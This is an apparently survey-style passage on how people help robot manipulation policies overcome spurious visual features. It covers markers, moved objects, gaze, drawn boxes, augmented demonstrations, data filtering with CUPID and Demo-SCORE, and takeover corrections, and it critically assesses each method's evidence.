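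Checking the edits does not help with preferences that are hard to put into words. Even *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, includes only preferences that people can express in language. An owner may find it easier to point to their mug than to describe it, so CIVIL, the teaching method from Dai and colleagues, lets people use physical markers as well as spoken prompts.

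## Correcting the robot with markers, gaze and moved objects

A person can show a robot the right mug by sticking a marker on it, looking at it, drawing a box around it or moving it, without explaining why it is the right one. In CIVIL, Dai and colleagues train a camera-driven policy with markers and spoken prompts collected while a person teaches the task, before the robot goes into use.

### How CIVIL uses markers and speech

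The markers are plastic cubes 2 cm wide, with printed patterns on five faces and adhesive on the sixth. A marker's position and orientation, or pose, can be calculated from a camera image of its pattern. To teach the coffee task, a person sticks markers on the cup and the coffee machine, then steers the arm through the task while saying things like "pick up the cup". A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a segmentation model, which finds named objects in video, draws a box around each object the person mentions. Objects next to a marker get a box too.

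The program then sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero, which removes the bowl unless part of it falls inside a box. It also paints over the markers in the recorded images, because the policy might otherwise learn to depend on them as another spurious visual feature.

An encoder network turns each masked image into a short list of numbers, or features, and the policy chooses actions from these. The first training phase minimises

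L = L_policy + L_explicit

L_policy is high when the policy gives a low probability to the action the person demonstrated. L_explicit is high when the features reserved for poses differ from the marker readings. If the marker shows the cup 40 cm along the counter and the matching feature has the value 45 cm, the difference adds to the loss. The remaining features have no set target, so they can encode anything in the masked image that helps predict the action, such as whether a light on the coffee machine is on.

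A robot in use has no markers or prompts, so it cannot produce masked images. The second phase therefore freezes the first encoder and the policy and trains another encoder on the original images. Its loss is the squared difference between the features the two encoders produce for the same moment. The new encoder then replaces the old one, so the robot can work from ordinary camera images.

This second phase can bring back the ambiguity that the mask removed. If the bowl stood beside the cup in every recording, the new encoder could infer the cup's position from the bowl and still match the first encoder perfectly. Dai and colleagues expect the new encoder to attend to the objects the person marked, but the loss does not require this. Their optional "play data" can help by adding images of new arrangements, with markers and prompts but no demonstrations. If the cup and bowl move separately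 in these images, the bowl no longer predicts the cup's position.

Dai and colleagues also argue that a short feature list saves demonstrations. Their formula for a linear policy implies that the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially as they claim. It gives each learned weight a variance of σ²/(N·v), where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's errors, v is the variance of each feature and N is the number of recorded moments. This variance does not depend on the number of features, d, but the predicted action combines the errors from all d weights. Its variance is therefore about dσ²/N, so twice as many features need about twice as many recorded moments for the same accuracy.

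### How well CIVIL worked

The first tests used CALVIN, a simulated workbench with a robot arm, coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. The simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes and poses. The team trained CIVIL and five alternatives on 10 to 120 demonstrations and repeated each training run ten times.

In one task, the arm had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre, while every alternative succeeded less than 20% of the time. At the sides, CIVIL succeeded in more than 80% of scenes and the alternatives in more than 50%. However, CIVIL also had an equal amount of play data, in which the block was in random places that probably included the centre. One alternative received these extra images, but none received the poses, so some of CIVIL's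 lead may come from the extra data.

In another task, the arm had to open the drawer if the bulb was on and move the door if it was off. A marker's pose does not show whether a bulb is lit, but if the person mentions the bulb, it stays visible in the masked image. CIVIL learned this task from 40 demonstrations. It did significantly better than four of the five alternatives, but the paper reports no significant difference from the fifth, ordinary imitation learning. In a third task, which combined block positions with the state of the bulb, CIVIL beat all five (p < .001).

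The team then planted a misleading cue in each of four tasks on a physical Franka arm.

| Task | Cue in every demonstration | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can with vegetables, a sauce bottle with meat | 20 | 40 |
| Press a red button | A yellow cup behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | A toy eggplant in the bowl and a carrot in front | 20 | 24 |

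The tests broke these pairings, and CIVIL succeeded more often than both alternatives in all four tasks. One alternative, Task-VIOLA, also lets a person pick out the relevant objects, but it has to find them again while the robot is working. It succeeded in fewer than 15% of scenes in every task. Dai and colleagues suggest this was partly because it lost track of objects once the gripper touched them. CIVIL avoids this problem because it needs boxes only during training.

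All the methods did worst on the bowl task. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the task's two stages, reaching the bowl and then pulling it. The mask may also have been less useful on this task, because a box around the bowl includes the eggplant inside it.

Ten people, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, then taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to give demonstrations with markers and speech, and another five to give them without. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. People gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and about eleven without.

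The team pooled the recordings and trained each method on seven minutes of them, which gave CIVIL 13 demonstrations and ordinary imitation 15. CIVIL succeeded in just over 77% of tests and ordinary imitation in about 40%, which corresponds to 21 and 11 successes out of 27 (nine scenes for each of three training runs per method).

This is good evidence that marking objects can be worth the time it takes. The paper also claims that CIVIL reduces total teaching time, but the study did not measure this because everyone had the same five minutes. The study also pooled the recordings, so no policy learned from just one person, which is how a household robot would learn.

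The study is weaker evidence about spurious features, because the distracting objects were in random places. The cup always started in the same spot, yet the robot failed to pick it up in 48% of tests with ordinary imitation and 15% with CIVIL. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more precise movement. Participants rated the markers and speech as intuitive and easy to fit into their teaching, but they did not rate ordinary demonstrations for comparison.

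### What it would take to use CIVIL after a failure

Dai and colleagues did not try to repair a policy that had failed in use. If a household robot trained with CIVIL on ceramic and metal mugs failed on a glass one, the owner could put a marker on the glass mug, name it, and move it around the counter while the cameras recorded. If the glass mug needed the same grasp, retraining the second encoder might be enough, with no new demonstrations.

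The marker would give the correct position whatever the mug was made of. But the targets for the other features would come from the first encoder, which was never trained on glass. If it encodes the masked glass mug incorrectly, the second encoder will learn the same error. The owner would then have to demonstrate the task with the glass mug and run both phases again.

A policy that learned without CIVIL, such as a typical VLA, has no features reserved for marker poses. A segmentation model could mask its training videos, but nobody can add marker readings to past demonstrations. The owner of a household robot is also unlikely to have those videos.

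Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher using markers may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one. Forgetting an important object is probably worse, since it leads to over-correction.

### Moving the object instead of the arm

A person who sees a robot arm pass too close to a laptop can push the arm away, but the push also changes the arm's distance from everything else, so the robot cannot infer which change the person wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person edits the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the person's change of judgement must be due to the moved object.

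Suppose the arm passes 50 cm from the edge of a table, with a laptop 70 cm and a cup 100 cm from the same edge. The person can add 20 cm between the arm and the laptop in two ways.

| Distance | At first | After pushing the arm to 30 cm | After moving the laptop to 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm to laptop | 20 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| Arm to cup | 50 cm | 70 cm | 50 cm |
| Arm to table edge | 50 cm | 30 cm | 50 cm |
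| Laptop to cup | 30 cm | 30 cm | 10 cm |

The person might have pushed the arm because of the laptop, the cup or the table edge. Moving the laptop rules out, as reasons for the push, the arm's distance from the cup and the edge, its posture and the length of its path. It works like the extra demonstration that separated the cup from the bowl, because it changes one object and leaves the one next to it unchanged.

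The last row is still ambiguous because moving the laptop also brings it closer to the cup, and the person might have wanted that. A second edit that moves only the cup could resolve this. An object edit can also express preferences that a push cannot, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop, since moving the arm does not change the distance between them.

FERRET, Ngui and colleagues' system, learns from sequences of such edits. A sequence might start with the laptop under the arm's path and end with it far away. FERRET trains a network to score each moment, with the score falling as the laptop moves away. This score becomes a new feature in the robot's reward. The network's inputs are the objects' positions, types and properties, so FERRET does not change a camera-driven policy.

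The researchers compared several versions of the network in three scenarios. In the first, the robot had to avoid a laptop. All versions could learn this from movements of the arm, but only the relational model learned it equally well from movements of the laptop. This model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop to the right changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the gripper to the left. The graph-based versions learned to avoid too wide an area.

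In the second scenario, a cup that the robot could ignore stood next to the laptop. Every version trained on movements of the arm learned to avoid the place where both objects had been. The relational model learned something close to the right preference when it was trained on movements of the laptop instead. This is the clearest evidence for correcting the robot by moving objects.

In the third, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The graph versions did better here and learned that a closed cup was almost harmless. The researchers generated every example themselves, so the experiments do not show whether ordinary people would make useful edits or how long they would take. Moving objects in a real kitchen also isn't always practical. The team's extended-reality system avoids this by letting people move virtual objects around a virtual robot.

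### Recording where the teacher looks

Eye tracking requires no extra action from the person during a demonstration. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses it when training a policy on camera or game images. The method places a soft bright spot on each image where the person was looking, and fainter, wider spots where they looked just before and after. The later glances help because people often look at an object before it affects what they do.

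The extra training loss is the average squared difference between this gaze map and a map of how strongly the policy's image network responds to each part of the image. The policy therefore learns to respond most strongly where the person looked. It does not need an eye tracker after training.

The team recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They also made a second version of each game that showed the player's previous action on the screen, a misleading cue that de Haan and colleagues had used before. The table gives each method's average change in score compared with ordinary imitation learning.

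| Method | Normal games | Games showing the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| GRIL, which predicts gaze as well as actions | +5.2% | +12.8% |
| OREO, which hides random objects and uses no gaze | +13.0% | +11.3% |
| GABRIL combined with GMD, another gaze method | +22.7% | +32.7% |

Hiding random objects worked as well as GABRIL in the normal games, so gaze helped most when there was a strong misleading cue. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's improvement with other methods' improvements and is not the increase in scores.

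Gaze only partly solved the problem. With the misleading display, GABRIL beat ordinary imitation in 14 of the 15 games, but in 11 games it scored lower than ordinary imitation had without the display. In a driving simulator, where the team recorded 71 minutes of gaze, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy will ignore irrelevant features if the person's gaze does not respond to those features and the gaze map contains everything the policy uses. They acknowledge that the second condition is unrealistic. A gaze map can show that a driver looked at a traffic light, but not whether the light was red. The team also told participants to look only at the screen and discarded recordings in which they were distracted, which would be difficult in someone's kitchen. Their method also does not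 deal with cues that unfold over time, as when a policy keeps repeating its previous action.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used gaze to train a VLA for a physical robot. Twenty people controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the images. Because they were looking at the robot's own images, their view didn't have to be matched to the robot's. The program then estimates where each gaze point would appear in the robot's other cameras.

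During training, an extra loss compares the gaze map G with the policy's attention S, a set of weights showing how much each part of the image contributes:

L_attention = λ Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ/Sⱼ)

Here j stands for a small patch of the image, and λ sets the strength of the loss. If the person looked only at the mug and the policy gave the mug half its attention, the sum would be ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the other half went to a can of Coke or was spread over an empty table. The loss encourages the policy to look at the mug, but does not identify which other object is misleading it.

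With π0.5, this training raised the average success rate over 18 physical tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%. Pani and colleagues found that gaze worked best as a mild influence on attention, and that real gaze worked better than generic rules about where to look. But collecting the dataset took 100 hours of controlling the robot, for 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) avoided that work by using a model to predict where people would look, and raised success on one simulated benchmark from 85.9% to 95.5%. However, predicted gaze contains no information about what a particular owner wants.

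A person can also direct a deployed robot with their gaze. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), the operator of a humanoid robot wears eye-tracking glasses, and the policy uses their gaze to guide its actions. The owner could look at the mug they want, but this would guide only the current run and would not fix the policy's reliance on ceramic.

### Drawing on the robot's images

People can also mark the important regions by hand. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, EXPAND. A person watches a recording of a policy that is still learning a game, labels its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the relevant objects. The program then makes copies of each image with everything outside the boxes blurred, and trains the policy to value each action the same in the original and the copies.

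With a simulated teacher, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience than methods without boxes to play two simple games nearly perfectly. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no clear difference. Blurring the whole image did not help in any of the games, which suggests that the choice of region matters. The researchers also tried training the policy's attention to match the boxes, much as later gaze methods do, but this failed in all five games. They suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with learning to earn rewards, a conflict that does not arise when a policy copies demonstrations.

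Drawing a box on every image would be tedious, so EXPAND detects and tracks objects automatically and lets the person deselect the irrelevant ones. In a trial with a driving game, human teachers gave an average of 2,026 labels in 30 minutes when they also marked regions, compared with 2,405 when they did not. This is only 16% fewer, but the program applied each label to nearly two seconds of video, so people probably made far fewer than 2,026 separate judgements.

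Blurring also leaves some spurious features intact. A red table is still red after blurring, so a policy could continue to rely on its colour. CIVIL's black mask would remove the table completely.

*HoMeR* (2025) reduces the marking to a single point. While preparing demonstrations for a mobile robot, a person clicks on the important spot in selected frames, and the policy learns to move relative to it. In some tests, a vision-language model supplied the point from a request such as "point to the green cube". The policy could then pick out the right cube among distractors and handle an unfamiliar red cube.

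In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to do all the marking, arguing that drawing regions by hand is slow and error-prone and that recording gaze needs special equipment. Their training penalises the policy for responding to unmarked parts of the image. On a physical arm with distracting objects in the background, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 for ordinary imitation learning.

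In a driving simulator, AutoFocus-IL's automatic marks also scored about two points higher than the best method based on human gaze. The standard errors of its scores were about three to four points, so this does not show that the automatic marks were better. The result suggests that they can match human gaze when the relevant objects are obvious, such as pedestrians and traffic lights.

### What each signal can and cannot show

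| Signal | Effort | What it identifies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers and speech (Dai and colleagues) | Under 15 seconds to attach markers; about two fewer demonstrations in five minutes | An object and its exact pose | Objects the person forgets; cues inside the box |
| Moved objects (Ngui and colleagues) | Not measured with users | One object whose position matters | Which of its distances matters |
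| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues; Pani and colleagues) | No extra action, but an eye tracker | An approximate region at each moment | Things seen from the corner of the eye; glances at distractions |
| Boxes (Guan and colleagues) | About 16% fewer labels in the same time | A region in selected images | Cues inside the box; large areas of colour outside it |
| A clicked point (*HoMeR*) | A click on selected frames | A precise spot | Other relevant objects |

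Markers work best when the robot needs an exact position, while gaze suits tasks in which the important object keeps changing. Moving an object is the most direct way to separate two things that always appeared together, but so far this only works for robots that plan from a description of the scene.

Marking an object does not show whether its colour or its shape matters. If a robot fails on a glass mug, its owner would mark the mug, look at it or draw a box around it whether or not they cared about the material. A policy that relies on ceramic already uses the right part of the image, so these signals are better suited to misleading cues elsewhere in the image, such as a bowl beside the cup or a light on a dashboard. They are also poorly suited to correcting for camera position, which affects the whole image.

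An owner could show that material is irrelevant by swapping a ceramic mug for a glass one in the same place and accepting the same motion for both. Ngui and colleagues' virtual scenes allow similar changes, such as replacing a full cup with an empty one. However, their experiment with open and closed cups used arm movements, so it did not test whether people can teach a preference by swapping objects. Two real mugs are likely to differ in size, handle and weight as well as material, so the swap would not show the robot which difference the owner meant.

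Marks could still reduce the number of questions the robot has to ask the owner. If a search like DFA's traced a failure to the colour of an unmarked bowl, the robot could reasonably assume that the colour was irrelevant, provided the owner had not forgotten to mark the bowl. It would have to ask, however, if the search traced the failure to the material of the marked mug.

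## Changing the policy once the feature is known

Suppose a search has traced a robot's failure to the material of a mug, and the owner has said that material should not matter. The policy still has to change, and most methods change it through its training data, by altering the images in a demonstration, removing some old demonstrations, or adding new ones. These methods can work only if the resulting data include scenes in which the misleading feature varies while the right action stays the same.

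### Copying one demonstration across every value

If the owner calls a concept irrelevant, DFA fine-tunes the camera-driven policy on the owner's demonstration and on copies of it, one for each value of that concept. DFA edits the images in each copy and keeps the owner's actions. If the robot fails again, the owner gives another demonstration and the process repeats.

For the glass mug, the copies would show the same reach towards mugs of other materials, such as ceramic or metal. A policy that moves differently for glass would no longer fit these data.

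The owner's answer matters because the number of copies grows quickly with the number of concepts. The table gives the number of versions, including the original, for VIMA's 81 colours and 29 shapes. The last two columns assume a 30-second demonstration recorded at ten images per second and an editor that takes a tenth of a second per image.

| What varies | Versions | Images | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
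| Colour of one object | 81 | 24,300 | 41 minutes |
| Colour and shape of one object | 2,349 | 704,700 | 20 hours |
| Colour and shape of two objects | 5,517,801 | 1.7 billion | 5 years |

Making every version takes much less work in VIMA itself, because a whole demonstration there is a single pick-and-place movement. A designer could also avoid the work by making a random sample of the 5.5 million versions, but those copies would also change concepts that matter, such as the colour of the destination when the task is to put an object on the blue pan.

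Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary: at random, using answers from people who had seen only the failure, using answers from people who had also seen a counterfactual demonstration, and using perfect answers. They tested each fine-tuned policy on ten tasks that fitted the user's aim and reported that more accurate answers made fine-tuning more efficient.

However, the two human conditions were simulated. The program chose the right concept as often as participants had in the user study, and otherwise chose at random. Suppose varying the right concept gives 80% success and varying a random one gives 30%. If unaided people are right half the time and aided people 90% of the time, the expected success rates are 55% and 75%. As long as the right concept works better than a random one, conditions that choose it more often will tend to have higher success rates. The gap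 between random and perfect answers is therefore the useful result, because it shows how much there is to gain from asking people.

The comparison also covered only changes that the user wanted the robot to ignore, so it does not measure the damage when someone wrongly dismisses a feature. Participants did this in 21% of the cases where the feature mattered. All the fine-tuning took place in simulation.

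DFA fine-tunes only on the new demonstration and its copies, so the policy may also lose some of its earlier abilities. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, mix old demonstrations into every update to limit such forgetting, and describe this as standard practice. A household robot could do the same only if its manufacturer supplied some of the factory data.

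### When the old actions do not fit

Copying an action is valid only if the same movement works for every value of the concept. Peng and colleagues suggest reusing the actions for ceramic mugs when the glass mug has a similar size and shape. But the mugs may also differ in weight and friction. A gripper with two fingers, each pressing with force F, can hold a mug of mass m only if

2μF ≥ mg

where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and mug, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a ceramic mug weighs 350 g and has a coefficient of 0.5, while a wet glass mug weighs 300 g and has a coefficient of 0.2. The ceramic mug needs a force of 3.4 newtons and the glass one 7.4, so a grip of 5 newtons would lift the first and drop the second.

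In DFA the owner demonstrates with the glass mug, so the recorded actions fit glass. The copies of that demonstration pair the same actions with images of every other material, which the actions may not suit. A grip firm enough for wet glass is harmless to a ceramic mug but could crush a paper cup. The repair might therefore improve how the robot handles one object but spoil how it handles another that it used to manage.

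*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can fail because of a property that isn't visible in images. A physical robot arm learned to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf from demonstrations, 80 of which slid the bin and 40 of which picked it up and moved it. The trained policy always slid it. When the team changed how weight was distributed inside the bin without changing its appearance, the policy failed in every trial, and editing the images could neither reveal nor repair this fault.

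It is therefore much safer to reuse a movement on an object of a different colour than on one of a different material. Reusing it on an object of a different shape is the least safe, because an arm that lifts a mug by its handle cannot lift a bowl the same way.

### Generated images and video

In a simulator, DFA can redraw a scene exactly. For recordings of a real kitchen, a generative model has to produce the altered images, and these must still match the recorded actions. If the model shifts the mug by a centimetre while changing its colour, the recorded action will miss the mug in the new image by a centimetre.

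*RoboRender* (2026), a video generator that tries to prevent this, turns simulated demonstrations into realistic video while keeping the simulator's actions. The generator receives a depth video, which fixes the shape and movement of the scene, and a video of the robot alone, which fixes the arm. A text prompt controls the appearance. The researchers trained it on about 130,000 recordings of real robots and report that adding generated distractor objects made the resulting policy more robust to clutter.

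For a real demonstration, depth has to come from a camera or an estimate, and both are difficult with transparent objects. The glass mug is therefore a hard case even for a generator that follows depth closely.

The underlying video model also works in clips of 81 images, about eight seconds at ten images per second. A 30-second demonstration needs at least four clips, and *RoboRender* starts each new clip from the end of the previous one. An error in the mug's appearance or position can therefore carry over into later clips.

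Older tools edit each image separately. RoboEngine, for example, cuts out the objects and the robot and paints a new background behind them. *CRAFT* (2026) criticises this approach because the background can change from one image to the next and different camera views are not kept consistent. *CRAFT* generates whole videos instead. In one of its tests, policies trained on demonstrations with red objects had to handle grey ones. Generated video led to substantially higher success than recolouring the outlined object, probably because a real change of colour also alters shading and reflections.

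Changes of viewpoint are harder. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) explains that video models mainly learn how things look and do not explicitly represent a scene's geometry. Its system adds geometric information to make the new views physically plausible. Even so, generated views helped π0 rely less on camera position in experiments by Xing and colleagues.

All of these tools can vary whatever the designer chooses, but they don't determine what to vary. *PerturBot* (2026) makes that choice separately for each decision the policy takes. It alters the cue that the policy uses in place of the proper evidence, and only in ways that keep the recorded action correct. This could help with a feature that is misleading at one moment and essential at another, such as the movement of the car in front. DFA's copies, by contrast, change a concept for the whole run.

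### Removing the demonstrations that cause failures

Sometimes the training data contain the right behaviour, but too rarely. CUPID looks for the demonstrations that make a policy more likely to fail, so that a developer can retrain it without them. The person only has to label some runs as successes or failures, and nobody has to name the feature.

The method uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an action a′ that the policy took in situation s′, the influence of a training moment (s, a) is

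I = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ∇ℓ(s, a) is the gradient of the training loss on that moment. Counting that moment more heavily in training moves the policy's weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse adjusts the size and direction of the move for how strongly the other data constrain the weights. ∇log π(a′|s′) measures how such a move changes the probability of the action a′. A positive I means that the training moment made this action more likely.

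This alone does not show whether the action was good, so CUPID adds up a demonstration's influences on all the actions in a run, then multiplies the total by 1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed. The demonstration's score is the average of these results over all runs. Suppose a demonstration has totals of 0.6 and 0.4 on two failed runs and 0.3 on a successful one. Its score is (−0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3)/3, or about −0.23, which would make it a candidate for removal.

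For a large network, H is too big to compute directly, so Agia and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections. They also have to approximate action probabilities for diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise. The scores are therefore estimates, but CUPID needs only a rough ranking of the demonstrations.

The team tested it on a spurious feature with a physical Franka arm, which had to take a book off a shelf. The arm should pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book did not fall. The 120 demonstrations showed each movement equally often overall, but not equally often against each background.

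| Scene and correct movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, pull horizontally | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, pull vertically | 20 | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background pull the book horizontally. The team tested the policy only with that background, varying the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials and often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top.

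The team then used CUPID with 25 labelled runs to remove half of the training demonstrations, including many of the horizontal pulls with a white background. The retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise (p ≈ .007 by Fisher's exact test), but the size of the gain is less certain, since the 95% intervals for the success rate run from 27% to 63% before and from 65% to 94% after.

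CUPID also raised success on the recycling bin task from zero to between 84% and 88% by favouring the demonstrations that picked the bin up. Failures alone were enough for CUPID to identify the sliding demonstrations as harmful. Fine-tuning π0 on datasets filtered with a small policy also improved its performance on the bin task and a rope-tying task. Extensive pretraining had not taught π0 to ignore the weaker demonstrations.

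Removing demonstrations can only change the proportions of what the data already contain. None of the 120 demonstrations shows a lone book in front of a dark background, so after filtering, a dark background still always occurs with a vertical pull. In the example where the cup and the bowl always stood together, every subset of the demonstrations has the same ambiguity. A robot whose factory data contain no glass mugs cannot learn about them from filtered data.

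Removing too many demonstrations also harms the policy. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, and CUPID does not determine how many to remove. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy and requires the original data, so this is a repair for the manufacturer to make. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also presents CUPID as a way to interpret a policy. An engineer who looked through the lowest-scoring demonstrations on the bookshelf task might notice the white background, but CUPID does not identify what those demonstrations have in common.

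### Why Demo-SCORE blamed the stacked book

Demo-SCORE, an earlier filtering method, requires the same input from the person. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) run a trained policy, label each run, and train a small classifier to predict from a single moment whether the run succeeded. They then apply the classifier to the demonstrations and discard those with a below-average predicted chance of success. In simulation and on physical robots, this raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points when the data mixed reliable and unreliable ways of doing a task.

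On the bookshelf task, it appears to have misidentified the cause of failure. The policy tended to succeed when the book stood alone and to fail when another lay on top, so the stacked book predicted failure. The white background was present in every run, so it could not distinguish successes from failures. A classifier trained on these runs would therefore favour removing the demonstrations with a stacked book, although they are the only ones that show the vertical pull. Removing them strengthens the link between the white background and the horizontal pull.

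CUPID avoids this because it traces the failed action back to the demonstrations that made it likely. When the arm wrongly pulls horizontally, those demonstrations are the horizontal pulls in front of a white background.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Demo-SCORE. Chen and colleagues check the classifier on runs from several stages of training, whereas Agia and colleagues had only 25 runs from one stage. Agia and colleagues also gave the classifier camera images, while the original takes only the robot's joint readings as input. But runs from more stages probably would not have helped, because the background would have been white in all of them too.

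This is a general risk when people inspect failures. An owner who saw the arm fail only with stacked books would probably blame the stacked book as well. Someone has to change the background and run the robot again to show that the background contributes to the failure.

### Recording new demonstrations

If the data lack the combination that separates two features, someone can record examples of it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* points out that more data reduce reliance on a shortcut only when they add the relevant variation, and that collecting broadly is expensive. Once the feature is known, people can collect only the data that add that variation.

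In the linear example of the cup and the bowl, a few new recordings could be enough. Suppose the bowl always stood directly behind the cup in the old demonstrations, so they established only that the two weights sum to 1. The owner now records k new demonstrations with the bowl moved d cm away, and their hand is typically off by σ cm. The standard error of the estimated weight on the bowl is then σ/(d√k). With σ = 2 cm and d = 20 cm, one demonstration gives a standard error of 0.1, and four give 0.05. If the bowl later moves by 20 cm, errors of that size would put the reach off by 2 cm or 1 cm. Doubling d reduces the standard error as much as recording four times as many demonstrations.

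A neural network may need many more new recordings, because a handful contributes little to a loss dominated by thousands of old ones. Developers can also weight the new recordings more heavily in training. The recordings need not cover every combination, as Xing and colleagues' camera experiment showed with its third object.

A second person can also create this variation by disturbing the scene during the demonstration. Kshitiz and colleagues had one person operate a robot while another took packed items back out, turned objects round or blocked a placement. The operator continued each time without starting again. The same item might therefore need packing early or late, from different places and with different things already in the box, so the scene's appearance predicts the next action less reliably.

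The team trained one π0.5 policy on such data and another on standard demonstrations, and tested both on a physical two-armed robot that packed groceries. They then fine-tuned each policy on 20 of its own successful runs, mixed with the original data.

| | Standard demonstrations | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Success before fine-tuning | 20% | 60% |
| Success after fine-tuning | 20% | 85% |
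| Runs needed to collect 20 successes | 82 | 28 |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. In 11 of the 20 trials before fine-tuning, the policy trained on standard demonstrations packed a bag of chips when told to pack a stuffed yak. After fine-tuning, it knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 trials, and in six of those it then packed the gum, which it had not been told to pack. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations packed a wrong item in three trials before fine-tuning and in none after.

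Training a policy on its own successful runs is a poor way to remove a shortcut, because the shortcut affects which runs succeed. For example, a policy that always takes the chips succeeds only when the person wants chips. Every successful run then pairs the scene with the chips, so training on these runs teaches the same shortcut again.

With only 20 trials, the improvement from 60% to 85% and the drop from three wrong items to none could both be chance. The difference between the two policies after fine-tuning, 17 successes against four, is much too large to be chance. Kshitiz and colleagues infer the reliance on spurious cues partly from maps of the policy's attention. These maps are weak evidence on their own, but the wrongly packed items support the same conclusion.

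### Taking over during a run

A person can also correct the robot while it works. DAgger, a method from 2011, collects the expert's actions in situations the policy itself gets into and adds them to the training data. In the variant HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes control when the robot is about to fail.

A takeover can break a spurious correlation if it happens in a scene where following the misleading cue leads to the wrong action. For example, if the bowl is away from the cup and the arm heads for the spot beside the bowl, the person's correction towards the cup provides the missing information. Correcting a fumbled grasp while the bowl is in its usual place doesn't help determine how much weight the policy should give the cup and the bowl.

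By the time the person intervenes, the arm may already be halfway to the wrong object, so the recorded correction shows how to turn back from there but not how to choose correctly at the start of the run. Keeping the robot's part of the run as training data would be worse, because the policy would learn from its own mistaken reach.

People may also intervene too late or not at all. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections and found that people step in when the robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are often suboptimal. A robot that follows a spurious cue may not stall, for example when it carries the wrong mug to the table.

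*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on five to eight takeovers for each of three simulated kitchen tasks to test how well the corrections generalise. Success improved by 40% when the robot started in the scenes where the takeovers were recorded, but the improvement did not carry over to new object positions or new kitchens. The failures were mostly collisions and imprecise placements, so the result is indirect evidence about spurious features. Still, a takeover recorded in one kitchen does not show which parts of that kitchen prompted it.

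OopsieRecover therefore asks the person to say what the correction was for, such as keeping a mug upright. A vision-language model turns this sentence and the recorded movement into a small program that determines when the correction applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and computes a penalty, such as for tilting it. The system checks that the penalty was higher just before the person took over than during the correction, and revises the program if it wasn't.

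OopsieRecover leaves the policy unchanged. When the cost exceeds a threshold during a later run, the system takes several short action sequences from the policy, predicts where each would move the objects, and executes the one with the lowest cost. On setting a mug under a coffee machine in 25 new arrangements, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on at least as many takeovers. On a physical arm, with three to six corrections per task, it completed an average of 61% of each task, compared with 35% for the next best method.

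The simulated results are probably optimistic, because the system used the simulator's own physics to predict the outcome of each proposal. The programs describe positions and movements, but they cannot represent contact forces or hidden properties such as weight, or make a policy ignore a material. A program could favour moving towards the mug, but if the policy never proposes reaching towards glass, there may be no good proposal to select.

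*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) compares ways of collecting and using corrections. In one alternative to its own method, people watch the robot fail and then record complete demonstrations from similar starting scenes. This should work better than a takeover for failures caused by spurious features, because the recording includes the initial choice of object. In the paper's own method, people nudge the arm while the policy keeps running, and a second policy is trained to add these small adjustments to the first policy's actions. The second policy takes force as an input, which makes it better suited to handling a slippery glass mug. Small adjustments are less likely to help when the arm is heading for the wrong mug.

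The way the policy is trained on the new data also matters. One of the paper's comparison methods fine-tunes the policy on the corrections alone and freezes the part of the network that processes images. If that part responds very differently to glass and ceramic, the rest of the network has to compensate.

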